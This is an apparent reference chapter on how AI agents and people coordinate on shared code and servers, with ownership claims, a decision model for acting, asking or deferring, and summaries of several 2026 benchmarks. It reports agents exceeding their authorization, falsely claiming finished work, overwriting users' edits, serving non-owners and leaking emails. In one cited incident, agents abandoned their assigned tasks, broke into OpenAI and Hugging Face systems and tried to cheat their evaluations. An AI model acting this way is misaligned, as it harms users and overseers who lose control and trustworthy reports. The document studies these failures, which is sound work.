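A claim seems to work better when the software can refuse it. For comparison, Cho and Lee ran a version, on a different task, in which agents announced their claims as ordinary messages. In one of its two runs, both agents announced claims at the same moment, neither noticed the clash, and the finished program passed no tests. With the claim tool, which returns an error if another agent already holds the file, all seven runs succeeded. Nine runs are too few to compare success rates, but there is good reason to expect a difference, because an agent gets a refusal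 as the direct result of its own request, whereas it has to notice a message and work out that it conflicts with its plans.

Cho and Lee chose not to block agents that ignore a claim, and their transcripts include a case where this helped. In a run with three agents, one agent found that a faulty line in a teammate's file was holding up all the tests. It corrected the line, which a strict lock would have prevented, then reported the change and apologised.

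In a run with four agents, one agent claimed a file for transactions but still had not created it almost five minutes later. Another agent announced that it would write the file, then did so. The claim had no end time, so the second agent had to guess whether the first had stalled.

In 65 runs, an average of 11% of the files that agents changed were unclaimed, which broke the rules. Runs with at least one such file scored higher on average (0.67) than the others (0.58). This doesn't prove that ignoring claims improves the work, but it is a reason to allow small, urgent repairs as long as the agent reports them at once.

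### When each agent has its own request

The agents in AgentRoom worked on a single shared task, but on a system with several users, people may give their agents separate instructions without knowing of each other. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studied this with ParallACT, a benchmark of 155 pairs of requests for real open-source projects. Each request makes sense by itself, and every pair has a solution that satisfies both.

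In 85 contradictory pairs, both requests change the same code, and simply combining two separate solutions fails. In 70 complementary pairs, the two changes have to agree on an interface.

One contradictory pair of requests concerns Ansible, a tool for configuring servers. The first request is to make a name-checking function apply the same rules in two versions of Python. The second is to add an option that lets the function accept names with dots, such as "foo.bar". Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both requests when one agent had both, and whenever two agents took turns, but two agents working at the same time always failed. In one run, one agent rewrote the function without the new option while the other added the option to the old version. Each change passed its own tests, but the two could not be combined automatically.

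The table shows joint success, the percentage of pairs for which the final program satisfied both requests. Opus 4.8 ran on only 85 of the 155 pairs. The other columns cover all 155 and average the results of six combinations of agent software and open-weight models, which anyone can download.

| Setting | Opus 4.8, contradictory | Opus 4.8, complementary | Open-weight, contradictory | Open-weight, complementary |
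|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% | 60% | 72% |
| Two agents, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 19% | 53% |
| Two agents, aware of each other | 26% | 60% | 19% | 58% |
| Two agents with free-form messages | 20% | 63% | 24% | 66% |
| Two agents told to exchange messages at set points | 22% | 71% | 27% | 64% |
| Two agents with messages and each other's request | 56% | 83% | 48% | 71% |
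| Two agents, one turn each | 54% | 77% | 60% | 71% |
| Two agents, two turns each | 50% | 80% | 52% | 70% |

Better individual work would not have closed the gap. When the Opus 4.8 agents could run the tests for their own requests, each agent's change passed those tests in 98% of contradictory pairs, but the combined program satisfied both requests in only 38%. The merging tool was not the main problem either, since Mediratta and colleagues tried three ways of combining the changes, including a model trained to resolve conflicts, and counted a success if any of them worked.

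Awareness alone did not significantly help Opus 4.8 on either kind of pair. The open-weight models didn't improve on contradictory pairs. They gained five points on complementary pairs, which was significant overall but in only two of the six combinations. The agents had learned only that another agent was working on "a related requirement" and that they would not see its changes. They didn't know which code it would change or how, so they could do little differently. Muku's vague warnings about a teammate's edits failed in much the same way.

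Agents that received each other's requests and were told to solve both together did far better on contradictory pairs than agents that could only exchange messages, which supports this explanation.

Messages helped somewhat but increased the cost. On contradictory pairs, exchanging messages at set points raised the cost for Opus 4.8 from 1.14 to 1.63 times that of a single agent. Giving each agent its own inbox instead of a shared message file raised Opus 4.8 to 32% and 77% but barely changed the open-weight average.

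With two agents, taking one turn each worked about as well as any other arrangement and cost roughly the same as working at the same time without messages. The second agent can see the finished change and build on it. Mediratta and colleagues point out that this becomes impractical in a large organisation, where one agent might have to wait for 99 others. On a server with two or three agents, taking turns is a sensible default for any file that more than one of them needs.

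The researchers chose pairs that require coordination, so these percentages show how badly parallel work can go when agents clash, not how often they clash in everyday work.

### How agents fail after they agree

On contradictory pairs, the Opus 4.8 agents discussed the code they both had to deal with in 88% of conversations, and reached a concrete agreement on names, interfaces or who would edit what in 59%. But 61% of the runs with an agreement ended in a merge conflict, and only 19% of those runs succeeded.

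Sometimes both agents edited the same function to the agreed design but used different variable names, quotation marks or import orders, which caused merge conflicts. In other runs, both agents avoided the contested code altogether, or each left the merge to the other. The last case is like the server restart, where the administrator and the agent agreed on the result but each expected the other to produce it.

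Timing was another problem. Most agents sent a message before they started editing, but they checked for replies mainly at the start and end of their turn. They left about a third of the messages unread, and they read fewer than a quarter before making their first edit.

Agents that knew each other's requests were much more likely to settle who would edit the contested code. They did so in 85% of conversations about contradictory pairs of requests, and merge conflicts fell from about two thirds of runs to less than a fifth. Runs in which the agents named an owner for that code succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for other runs. Naming an owner may not explain the whole difference, since some pairs are probably easier both to divide and to solve. In 15% of runs, one agent did all the work and the other withdrew, which is reasonable for two agents but not for fifty.

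*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) had already found similar failures with earlier models. In each of the benchmark's 652 tasks, two agents each add a feature to the same program. The agents know about each other and can exchange messages, but they work in separate copies of the code. With GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, pairs succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that built both features. The researchers then read 50 failed runs and sorted them by cause.

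| Cause | Share of failures | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 42% | One agent clearly states what it is doing, but the other works as if that change won't exist |
| Commitment | 32% | An agent doesn't do what it promised |
| Communication | 26% | The agents fail to exchange information they need, such as the answer to a direct question |

In one example of a broken commitment, an agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had. After the merge, the check wasn't there. The agent's partner had relied on the report and had no access to the agent's copy of the code. Under the Basic Compact, an agent that can't do its part should say so, but this one said it had done its part. Khatua and colleagues recommend that agents make promises a partner can verify, for instance by pasting in the changed lines or a function's exact name and inputs.

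In CooperBench, messages between agents reduced merge conflicts but didn't significantly raise the success rate. The agents were fairly good at agreeing where each would work. Conflicts occurred in 29% of runs when either agent opened with a plan, compared with 52% otherwise. Agents that avoided conflicts also mentioned more line numbers and file paths. But agents often failed to agree on what the code should do. In one case, two agents divided the lines correctly but never discussed which values their code should use.

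Khatua and colleagues described many messages as vague, repetitive or wrong, while Mediratta and colleagues found the messages in their study mostly on target. Newer models may explain the improvement, although the tasks and the agent software also differed. In both studies, agents often made incompatible changes even after communicating well.

One remedy is to show agents information when they open the code it concerns, instead of relying on them to check their messages. In AECP, Xue and colleagues' system for enforcing interfaces, an agent can attach a finding to a file or function, and the software shows it to any other agent that opens that code. The software can also run a small test attached to the finding, and it withdraws the finding if the test later fails. In one set of runs, the software delivered at least one finding to another agent in 84% of tasks. Claims could work the same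 way, so an agent opening the backup settings would immediately see that another session is changing them.

### Overwriting after a hand-off

Taking turns avoids simultaneous edits, but the second agent can still remove the first one's work. Mediratta and colleagues counted an overwrite whenever an agent deleted at least half of the lines the previous agent had just added. This happened in 23% of hand-offs on contradictory pairs and 5% on complementary pairs. The final program satisfied the first agent's request in 37% of runs with an overwrite and 73% of runs without one.

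When agents could see the edit history, they overwrote each other's work in 30% of hand-offs, up from 15% without it. The researchers had expected the history to help agents preserve more of each other's work. In runs with two turns each, agents also got into loops like those between Kubernetes controllers, where one removed the other's lines and the other put them back. The share of runs with such a loop rose from 15% to 39%.

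The transcripts suggest an explanation. An agent that could see from the history who had made a change often compared it with its own request, decided it was a failed attempt at the same job, and replaced it. Without the history, agents sometimes treated the same code as part of the existing program and extended it. The history also let agents restore an earlier version with a single command.

The extra overwriting had a smaller effect on the final result. With one turn each on contradictory pairs, joint success fell from 54% to 50% for Opus 4.8, which was not significant, and from 60% to 53% for the open-weight models.

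If a record lists only who changed what, as the ownership records in Kubernetes do, the next agent may treat a change as a mistake. For example, adding "because the web developer needs the images backed up" to "Changed by session 14" makes it much clearer that the change serves a separate purpose.

### What a claim needs besides a name

A claim needs only a name and an end time when the job takes two minutes and only one party needs to do it, such as restarting the website. A claim for a change that affects other people's work should include more information. The claim below is an untested example.

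```
TASK:        add the website's images to the nightly backup
Holder:      agent, session 14
Expires:     10:40, unless renewed
Domain:      nightly backup; the administrator agreed at 10:05
Reason:      the web developer needs the images after a disk failure
Changes:     the list of folders in the backup settings, nothing else
Result:      images in the "images" folder of each backup, names unchanged
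Combining:   session 14 merges this with session 15's new restore test
Check:       restore one image and compare it with the original
Status:      in progress
```

The line about the domain keeps the claim separate from ownership. Session 14 may edit one list until 10:40, but it can't decide how long to keep the backups. The stated reason gives a later agent grounds to keep the change, even if that agent's request has nothing to do with images.

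"Changes" covers where the session will work, and "Result" covers what others can rely on. Session 15 needs both, because it could stay out of the settings file and still write a test that looks for the images in the wrong folder. It should also confirm this division of work before it starts, by replying, "I will test the 'images' folder and leave the merge to you." In the CooperBench pairs that divided their work successfully, both partners confirmed the division.

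The check lets session 15 verify that the work is finished instead of trusting a message. Once the check succeeds, session 14 should change the claim's status to "finished" and keep the claim. If it deleted the claim, the next session would find the task free and might do it again, as the agents with only locks did in Sarkar's simulation.

Writing a full claim takes time, so the company should use them only for changes that overlap with somebody else's work. Even a full claim helps only if others see it, so the software should show it when they open the file or block a second claim.

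None of these experiments included a person working alongside the agents. An agent can follow an instruction to acquire a lease before every edit, but an administrator who opens the backup settings in a text editor probably won't acquire one first.

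## When an agent should act, ask or leave the work to its owner

If an administrator edits the backup settings without making a claim, the agent has to work out whether the job is taken. The agent has the same problem when it finds a failed timer or an outdated library that no declaration or claim clearly covers. It can do the work, prepare it for somebody's approval, ask, or leave it alone, and any of these can be a mistake.

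### A procedure for a single action

An agent could go through four steps before changing anything on the small server. Like the model declaration, these steps are an untested illustration.

1. Identify the domain. The agent lists everything the action would change, including side effects. Installing an update belongs to system updates, but the restart afterwards also affects any job that is running.
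2. Look up the owner in the declaration, and check whether another party has a current claim.
3. Check that the owner is active. The agent looks at when the job last ran, whether the owner has answered recent messages and whether the entry's review date has passed.
4. Act, propose, ask or leave it, depending on the answers.

| What the agent finds | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It owns the domain, or the entry allows it to do this task | Acts, and records what it did | Runs June's test restore |
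| Somebody else owns the domain, and the agent knows what change is needed | Proposes the change | Sends the administrator a corrected backup path to approve |
| It cannot tell who owns the work or whether the owner still does it | Asks | Finds that the backup timer last ran in March |
| Somebody else owns the domain and is doing the work | Leaves it | Finds last night's backup in the folder |

Proposing a finished change is usually better than asking an open question, because the owner can approve it with one word. But the agent has to prepare the change outside the live system.

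The person giving an instruction may not own the part of the system it affects. If the web developer tells the agent to move the backup to 4 a.m., the agent should pass this to the administrator as a proposal, since the developer is allowed to use the agent but doesn't own scheduling.

### No owner, two owners or an absent owner

Suppose the website's security certificate expires in ten days and the declaration has no entry for certificates. The agent should first look for an existing renewal job, then find out from the administrator who owns renewals. A line such as "for anything not listed here, ask the administrator" would give the agent somebody to ask about every gap. If the administrator tells the agent to renew the certificate this once, that doesn't make it the owner of renewals. Somebody should still add an entry, or next year the administrator may assume that the agent will renew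 the certificate again.

A declaration may list two owners for the same part by mistake, but more often a single action affects two owners' domains. For example, if the agent compresses old logs to free disk space, it also changes what the nightly backup copies. Both owners must agree to an action like this. If they disagree, the agent should leave the system as it is and send both positions to whoever is accountable for the result, rather than follow the owner who wrote last.

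When an administrator is on holiday, the agent can wait or go to a deputy. If the administrator has left the company, the agent should ask the director to appoint a new owner and meanwhile keep the existing jobs running unchanged. The agent shouldn't treat silence as approval unless the owner agreed to that beforehand, as in "if I haven't replied within two days, restart the server".

In an emergency, waiting for the owner does damage too. If the declaration doesn't define emergencies in advance, the agent has to decide for itself what counts as one. In an emergency, the agent should take the smallest step that stops the damage and that the owner can reverse. It should immediately tell the owner, who keeps ownership of the domain.

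### A simple model of the choice

The following model is this reference's own, and nobody has tested it. It covers work that the declaration leaves open, and it uses five quantities:

- *p* is the chance that another party is handling the job. A deliberate decision not to do the job, such as keeping the database at its old version, counts as handling it.
- *B* is the benefit if the agent does the job and nobody else is handling it.
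- *D* is the damage if the agent does the job and somebody else is handling it.
- *C* is the cost of asking, mainly the interruption.
- *W* is the loss from waiting for an answer when nobody is handling the job.

On average, the three choices are worth:

- acting: (1 − *p*)*B* − *pD*
- asking: (1 − *p*)(*B* − *W*) − *C*
- leaving it: 0

The formula for asking assumes that the owner answers correctly. The agent then does the job a little late if nobody is handling it, and otherwise has only asked an unnecessary question.

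Suppose *B* = 10, *D* = 40, *C* = 1 and *W* = 1, so interfering does four times as much harm as the job does good.

| Chance that somebody is handling it | Acting | Asking | Leaving it | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 9.00 | 7.82 | 0 | Act |
| 0.50 | −15.00 | 3.50 | 0 | Ask |
| 0.95 | −37.50 | −0.55 | 0 | Leave it |

Setting the formulas equal gives the points where the best choice changes. Acting beats asking when *p* is below (*W* + *C*) / (*W* + *D*), which is 2/41, or about 0.05. Asking beats leaving the job when *p* is below 1 − *C* / (*B* − *W*), which is 8/9, or about 0.89. With these numbers, an agent that knows little about who does what should nearly always ask.

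An accurate declaration makes many of these questions unnecessary by moving *p* towards 0 or 1. Suppose the agent starts at *p* = 0.5 and asking is worth 3.5. If the declaration settles whether anyone is handling the job, the agent acts in the half of cases where nobody is and leaves the job alone in the other half, for an average of 5. Of the 1.5 gained, 1 comes from not asking and 0.5 from not waiting.

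The best choice also depends on how much harm a duplicate would do. A second test restore does hardly any. With *D* = 1, acting is better than asking at any *p* below 1, and better than leaving the job to its owner when *p* is below about 0.91. This is why the model declaration allows anybody to run extra tests.

Emergencies raise the benefit of acting and the loss from waiting. With *B* = 100, *W* = 90 and the other numbers as before, acting at *p* = 0.5 is worth 30 and asking is worth 4. The agent should act whenever *p* is below 0.7. If the owner can easily reverse the step, *D* is smaller and the case for acting is stronger.

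Nobody will know these quantities exactly, and an agent may estimate *p* badly. An agent allowed to recalculate every rule could also justify touching the backups whenever the timer seemed inactive. The rule "leave each domain to its owner" should therefore take priority over the calculation. The model also omits a person's interest in making their own decisions, which matters even when the agent's decision would do no damage.

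### How often agents exceed their authorization

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates that interest with a user called Emily, who asks her agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. By the time it gives her a list, it has already archived several threads and deleted a handful of messages. Nothing important is lost, so the model above would record almost no damage, but Emily had asked for advice and kept the decision for herself.

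The benchmark AuthorizationBench has 286 tasks, which researchers developed from 44 documented cases in which an agent did more than its user had authorized. Each task has an instruction, criteria for finishing, and one or more actions that the instruction doesn't authorize. In one task, the agent may read a forum to diagnose a programming error but may not post there from the user's account.

The test environment did not block the unauthorized actions, and the agent could always finish its task without them. It could also consult a simulated user, who replied only when asked. The researchers ran every task with four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three agent frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs.

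Agents exceeded their authorization in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol in its best combination to 26.6% for GLM 5.3 in its worst. It was about the same in runs where agents successfully completed the task (19.1%). Overall, more reasoning made little difference, with rates of 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort.

In matched pairs of tasks, the researchers also found that agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures in the task or its surroundings (23.5%) than when somebody had planted malicious instructions (17.6%). A company can't assume its agent will stay within bounds just because nobody is attacking it.

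In other pairs, the unauthorized action directly harmed safety or privacy in only one version. Agents took the action in 17.9% of runs with such harm and 20.8% of runs without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Under the model above, greater damage should make an agent much more reluctant to act. Of the four AI models, only Gemini 3.8 Flash was significantly more careful when the action caused such harm.

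Agents consulted the user before finishing in 31.8% of runs, and they overstepped in 14.0% of those, compared with 21.6% of the rest. The association between asking and overstepping less often remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, framework, reasoning effort and type of task. It doesn't prove that asking reduced overstepping, because the runs in which agents chose to ask may have differed in other ways.

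The simulated user was also an unusually good owner. It was always available and refused every unauthorized proposal, while a real administrator may be asleep or may approve a request without reading it. The tasks had a five-minute limit. The benchmark counted only the unauthorized actions on its list, so agents may have overstepped in other ways.

### What users complain about

People who use agents report them overstepping more often than being too cautious. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, October 2026) classifies failures in which an agent carries out a task in a way its user didn't expect. The study collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026 and mostly about coding or running language models. People and a language model developed 23 categories from the posts, then a model labelled the whole collection and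 found 6,623 instances of failure in 4,367 posts.

Four of the categories concern the choice between acting and deferring.

| Failure | Instances | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|
| Expanding the task beyond what the user requested | 498 | 7.5% |
| Taking a consequential step without asking | 276 | 4.2% |
| Asking when it should have gone ahead | 81 | 1.2% |
| Stepping outside its assigned role | 52 | 0.8% |

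In an example of the last kind, a user wanted only recommendations, but the agent began rewriting the text. Another category covers plans the user never asked for. One complaint there was that an agent kept proposing unnecessary parts, such as a new email service when one already existed, a problem that would be familiar to anyone working on the small server.

These are counts of complaints, so they don't show how often each failure happens. People are more likely to post about a deleted folder than about an unnecessary question. When the researchers surveyed 73 experienced users, the failures those users had encountered most often were not the ones reported most on Reddit. The model that labelled the posts also missed about a third of the failures that people found in a test sample.

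The survey participants rated asking too often as one of the mildest failures, at 1.93 on a five-point severity scale. They rated acting without asking as both serious and hard to notice. A question is easy to notice because it interrupts somebody, whereas an unrequested change may go unnoticed for weeks. But only 14 to 17 people rated each category, and they rated single incidents, not the effect of many interruptions in a day.

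After throwing away an agent's changes and redoing the work by hand, one participant started spelling out the scope of each task and checking the changes directly instead of trusting the agent's summary. Spelling out the scope amounts to writing a small declaration for each task.

### Agents that serve whoever is asking

An agent needs to keep track of whom it is working for in order to defer to the right person. In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks looking for weaknesses in agents that had email, chat and broad access to their own machines. The study uses "owner" to mean the person who set up and controls an agent, not the owner of a domain.

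The agents did most of what non-owners asked, even when it served no purpose for the owner, unless a request looked openly suspicious. One agent gave a non-owner a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that person. In another case, an agent disabled its own email setup to protect a non-owner's secret. The message containing the secret remained on the mail provider's server, and the owner had to reinstall the setup.

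The researchers conclude that such agents do not reliably understand whom they serve, who else their actions affect and what they owe to each. They tend to satisfy whoever asks most urgently, most recently or most forcefully. On the small server, an agent like this might move the backup because the web developer sounded stressed.

An ownership declaration tells an agent who owns what, but it doesn't prove who is sending a message. In one test, a researcher emailed two agents, claimed to be their owner and warned that an impostor had taken over the owner's usual accounts. Both agents rightly refused to believe this, but they checked the story by asking the account that had supposedly been taken over. They also rejected every other form of proof, so an owner who really had been locked out could not have regained control. A company should agree on a second way to confirm changes of ownership,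 such as a call to the director.

The study looked for examples of failure and did not measure how often they occur. Some agents refused requests that others accepted. One agent moved a file for a non-owner, and another refused to. After the two compared what they had done, the first asked their owner which approach was right. This was a good question because one answer could settle many later requests.

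The same group of agents also depended too much on their owners. They readily asked for detailed instructions, even when told to work on their own, and rarely used the timers that would have let them continue a task unprompted. The researchers think faults in the timers may explain part of this, but saw little change after a repair. An agent can be too willing to help strangers and too dependent on its owner at the same time. Telling it to ask more often would address only the problem with strangers, and only if it asked the right person.

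### Training agents to leave decisions with people

Written rules and permissions work from outside the model. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) argues that developers should also train agents to leave agreements, commitments and project priorities to their human users.

Declaring ownership takes some work at first but saves work later, much like agreeing on roles in a group. Sunehag gives an example with two programs that each receive one bit and together have to report whether the bits differ. With fixed roles, one program sends its bit and the other reports the answer, which takes 13 operations. Without roles, both programs send and both report, which takes 18. Agreeing on roles takes three extra operations once and saves five on every later task.

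But the notes and roles that save work can also carry commitments from one task into the next. Agents that organise themselves may then start to pursue shared goals that no user gave them, including keeping their own group going. Sunehag cites an incident from July 2026 that OpenAI and outside investigators described the following month. Agents in hundreds of separate runs used shared files as message boards. Some abandoned their assigned tasks to join collective projects, and the agents broke into systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They recognised that hacking Hugging Face was outside their task and sometimes expressed ethical hesitation, but this very rarely limited what they did.

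Sunehag would let an agent do extensive work and direct other agents within a mandate the user has approved, without seeking approval for every step. The agent would go back to the user only for commitments beyond that mandate, including when another agent or a person it isn't assigned to follow tried to redirect it. For example, the agent on the small server could schedule its own test restores without asking, but it would have to ask before promising another agent that it would take over the backups.

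This argument is about what training should aim for, and Sunehag does not test it by training a model. The incident happened during training and security evaluations, which are very different from looking after one company's server. "The user" is also too simple a category when several people share a system. If the web developer is the agent's user and the administrator owns the backups, an agent that left every commitment to its user would take the backup decision to the developer instead of the administrator.

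Developers' published descriptions of how they want their models to behave touch on the same choice. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, a model working as an agent should fill in details missing from an instruction while carefully controlling real-world side effects. If the instruction is "keep the server healthy", the guidance on filling in details encourages the agent to choose a backup method, and the guidance on side effects gives it a reason to check for an existing timer. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) also lists "staying within bounds" among the ways to reduce the impact of a model's mistakes.

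Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* sets out the values and behaviour the company intends for its Claude models. Anthropic uses it in training and treats it as the final authority on Claude's intended character, but warns that the model's behaviour may not always match it. A general document cannot list who owns the backups on a particular server, so even a model that followed it perfectly would need a local declaration of ownership.

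AuthorizationBench tested a model from each of these developers, but it didn't test versions without training on the documents, so it can't show what that training achieved. The software around a model also made a difference, as GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 13.5% of runs in OpenAI's framework and 18.9% in Anthropic's. The models differed in how often they consulted the user before finishing, from 8.3% of runs for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 45.6% for Claude Sonnet 5.

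A test of whether training has taught an agent to defer would have to count unnecessary questions and neglected jobs as well as oversteps. Otherwise, an agent could get a perfect score by asking about everything or doing nothing. The test should also include tasks that the agent can't complete within its authority. In the incident that Sunehag describes, the agents that began looking for ways to cheat their evaluation were usually ones that had accidentally received an impossible task. An agent needs to learn that "I can't do this without the administrator" is an acceptable result.

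### When an agent defers too much

An agent that leaves everything to others can do as much harm as one that interferes. In the experiment by Mediratta and colleagues, for instance, each agent sometimes left a merge to the other. In the model above, an agent that leaves a job when *p* is only 0.02 gives up a benefit of 9. If the job is the company's only backup, the loss could be far greater, and it may stay hidden until a disk fails.

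An outdated declaration can cause the same mistake, because it leads the agent to estimate *p* at close to 1 when it is really close to 0. The check on whether the owner is active is meant to prevent this. Even when the agent leaves a job to its owner, it can still report that the job seems undone.

Constant questions have a less obvious cost, which is that people stop reading them. Some of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues approved requests by default. To include this in the model, let *r* be the chance that the owner mistakenly tells the agent to go ahead when somebody else is already handling the job. Asking is then worth:

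(1 − *p*)(*B* − *W*) − *prD* − *C*

With the original numbers and *p* = 0.5, this comes to 3.5 − 20*r*. If the owner wrongly approves more than 17.5% of such requests, the agent should leave the job alone rather than ask. If the owner approves everything, asking is worth −16.5, which is worse than acting without asking, because the agent does the same damage after an interruption and a delay.

The company can make the agent's questions easier to answer well. The agent could save routine questions for a daily message and send only urgent ones immediately. Each question should include what the agent found and what it will do if it gets no answer. An administrator who is asked only "May I create a backup job?" might quickly say yes without remembering when the existing one last ran. The agent could include that fact by asking, "Your backup timer last ran in March. Do you have another backup,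 or should I prepare a new job for you to approve?"

Owners can also be wrong, and an agent can disagree with a decision while accepting that it is the owner's to make. Suppose the administrator stores the backups on the same disk as the original files, so that one disk failure would destroy both. The agent should explain the risk and propose another location. If the administrator refuses, the agent should raise this with the director, provided the company has agreed to this route. It shouldn't quietly move the backups or tell anybody that the data is safe.

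Deciding whether to act, ask or leave the work to its owner is harder when the mistake is small and easy to correct, like the faulty line that an agent repaired for a teammate in AgentRoom. Agents may instead keep a faulty edit if a user made it. An owner could allow small repairs in advance, such as correcting a misspelled folder name.

The administrator can review the agent's questions, its unrequested changes and any jobs that nobody did once a month, then adjust when the agent should act, ask or leave the work to its owner. If a question comes up twice, the administrator should add a line to the declaration that answers it. If the administrator has approved the same kind of proposal ten times without changing anything, the agent can probably stop asking about it.

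## When a human and an agent change the same thing

At 10:00 the administrator of the small server opens the backup settings in a text editor. A minute later the agent reads the same file, because it has the administrator's permission to add the website's images to the nightly backup. The administrator changes the retention period for each copy from 30 days to 60 and saves at 10:04. At 10:05 the agent adds the image folder to the version it read earlier and saves the whole file. The backup now includes the images, but the server keeps each copy for only 30 days again, and nobody has seen an error message.

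This is a lost update, in which the second writer erases the first writer's change without having seen it. The administrator can just as easily erase the agent's change by leaving an old version open and saving it after the agent has finished.

### Copies, locks, version checks and merging

Programmers have several ways to prevent lost updates, and each would have changed what happened at 10:05.

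| Method | What happens at 10:05 | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate copies | The agent saves to its own copy, and somebody combines the two later | The server runs on one set of settings in the meantime |
| Lock | The agent waits until the administrator closes the file | The administrator may forget to lock it, or go to lunch and leave it locked |
| Version check | The save fails, and the agent has to read the file again | The agent still has to decide what to do about the newer version |
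| Automatic merging | The software puts both changes into the file | The combination may make no sense |

A version check suits people best, because they don't have to do anything before they start editing. *Agentic State Transfer* (2026), an Internet-Draft on people and programs that update the same object from different views, points out that HTTP already has one. The server gives each version of a resource a tag, and a program sends the tag back with its change. NHS Wales' technical guidance, *Concurrency control*, requires the server to refuse the change if the tag no longer matches. The Internet-Draft warns that a tag protects only the resource it came from. If an agent reads a summary page and then changes the settings file behind it, the summary's tag can't show whether the file has changed.

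A plain file on the small server has no such tags. Just before saving, the agent can compare the file with the version it read earlier. This would have caught the change at 10:04, but not one made in the last fraction of a second before the save.

Automatic merging goes further by keeping both parties' edits. Suppose the administrator had changed the 30 days to 60, and the agent had changed them to 10 because the disk was filling up. Software that merges character by character would delete the old "30" and keep both insertions, so the server might now store each copy for 6,010 days. Better software could detect the clash, but it couldn't work out whether the company needs disk space more than a long history. The ownership declaration can settle the clash by leaving the administrator to decide how long to keep copies. The setting should therefore be 60 days, and the agent should report that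 the disk is filling up.

### An agent that knows about the edit

An agent can also undo an edit it has been shown. In *Agent reverts my manual edits in between queries*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user describes asking the agent for some code, correcting the wording by hand and then asking the agent to extend the code. The user had seen the agent often restore the old wording over many months.

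Cursor's staff confirmed the problem. Between requests, the agent receives a list of the user's manual edits, and its prompt tells it to leave alone anything the user has reverted. But the model treats this instruction as "a guideline, not a hard rule", so it sometimes overwrites the edits anyway. The staff suggested starting the next request with a sentence such as "I manually edited X, keep it as is", or trying a different model. A version check isn't enough to prevent this, because the agent can have up-to-date information and still overwrite the edits. One thread doesn't show how often that happens.

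Cursor could presumably turn the guideline into a hard rule and block every change to a line that the user has edited. But then the agent couldn't fix mistakes in that line, such as a misspelled folder name, or update the line when something it depends on changes.

### When the user's edit conflicts with the user's request

People and agents often write code in the same session. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to log them. In 33.9% of the sessions, the person and the agent each wrote some of the code the developer saved to the project. The person wrote all of it in 25.0%, and the agent wrote nearly all of it in the remaining 41.1%.

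*Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) analysed the same collection and found changes by the user in 59.0% of sessions. That is almost exactly the sum of the first two groups, so it probably includes many sessions in which the agent only answered questions or ran commands. It also doesn't show how often the user and the agent worked on the same lines. Still, a benchmark in which only the agent changes the code leaves out something that users regularly do.

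Tan and colleagues built SWE-Touch, a benchmark from August 2026, to test the hardest version of this situation, in which the user's edit is wrong. They took 200 programming problems from an existing benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, where tests determine whether a solution works. They prepared the edits in three steps:

1. Three models tried to solve each problem alone. The researchers compared which lines the models had changed or read, to find the code that mattered most.
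2. A separate agent wrote a small, plausible edit near that code, based on a mistaken idea of what the program should do. The edits changed seven lines on average.
3. The researchers checked that the edit didn't solve the problem by itself, and that the correct solution failed when they combined it with the edit.

They obtained edits for 192 problems, and the other eight got only a message from the user. For 42 of the 192, the correct solution no longer fitted the edited file, so they couldn't test the two together.

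When an agent reached the relevant code, the software inserted the edit, up to three times per run. Each time, a simulated user sent a message saying the edit was right and the agent should build on it. By the third message, the user was insisting that the agent stop reverting it.

The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved, averaged over three runs. The changes come from unrounded figures.

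| Model | Working alone | With the user's edits | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2% | 83.3% | −1.8 |
| GPT 5.5 | 80.5% | 79.2% | −1.3 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 76.5% | 62.7% | −13.8 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 75.7% | 66.2% | −9.5 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 75.2% | 70.3% | −4.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74.8% | 63.8% | −11.0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 72.7% | 68.3% | −4.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 70.3% | 64.3% | −6.0 |
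| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 57.2% | 40.7% | −16.5 |

Scores fell by 7.7 points on average. A model's performance when working alone was a poor predictor of how well it coped with the edits. MiniMax M2.7 fell from third place to eighth, while Qwen 3.7 Max rose from fifth to third.

Interruption alone didn't cause the lower scores. When Tan and colleagues gave seven of the models a helpful but incomplete edit, the models' average score changed by 0.1 points, whereas the conflicting edits lowered it by 7.2 points. In a smaller test with four models, messages without an edit had little effect, and an edit without a message lowered every model's score. Adding the message to the edit didn't reliably help, but these messages defended the mistake, so the result isn't evidence against announcing edits.

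The researchers then examined the 526 runs in which a model failed a problem it had solved alone. In 63.3% of them, the user's conflicting code was still active at the end. In another 13.9%, the agent had replaced it with something else wrong, and in 11.6% it had corrected only part of the problem. A language model assigned these labels, with a second and sometimes a third pass to check them.

In one problem, Django was saving a record to the wrong database. The simulated user added a check that made the program skip every database except the default one. GLM 5.1 corrected the faulty line but apparently left the check in place, so the correction had no effect where it was needed. Claude Opus 4.8 failed a different problem. It mistook the user's messages for false instructions that an attacker had planted in the output of its commands, and ignored them. It then wrote the correct solution but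 left three copies of the user's code below it. An agent needs a trustworthy way to find out who made an edit before it can give that edit proper weight.

The user in these tests has authority over both the request and the edit, and no solution can satisfy both. Deferring to the owner therefore doesn't settle what to do, and keeping the latest human change gives the wrong result. Always removing the edit would also be a bad rule, because a real user may have changed their mind about the request.

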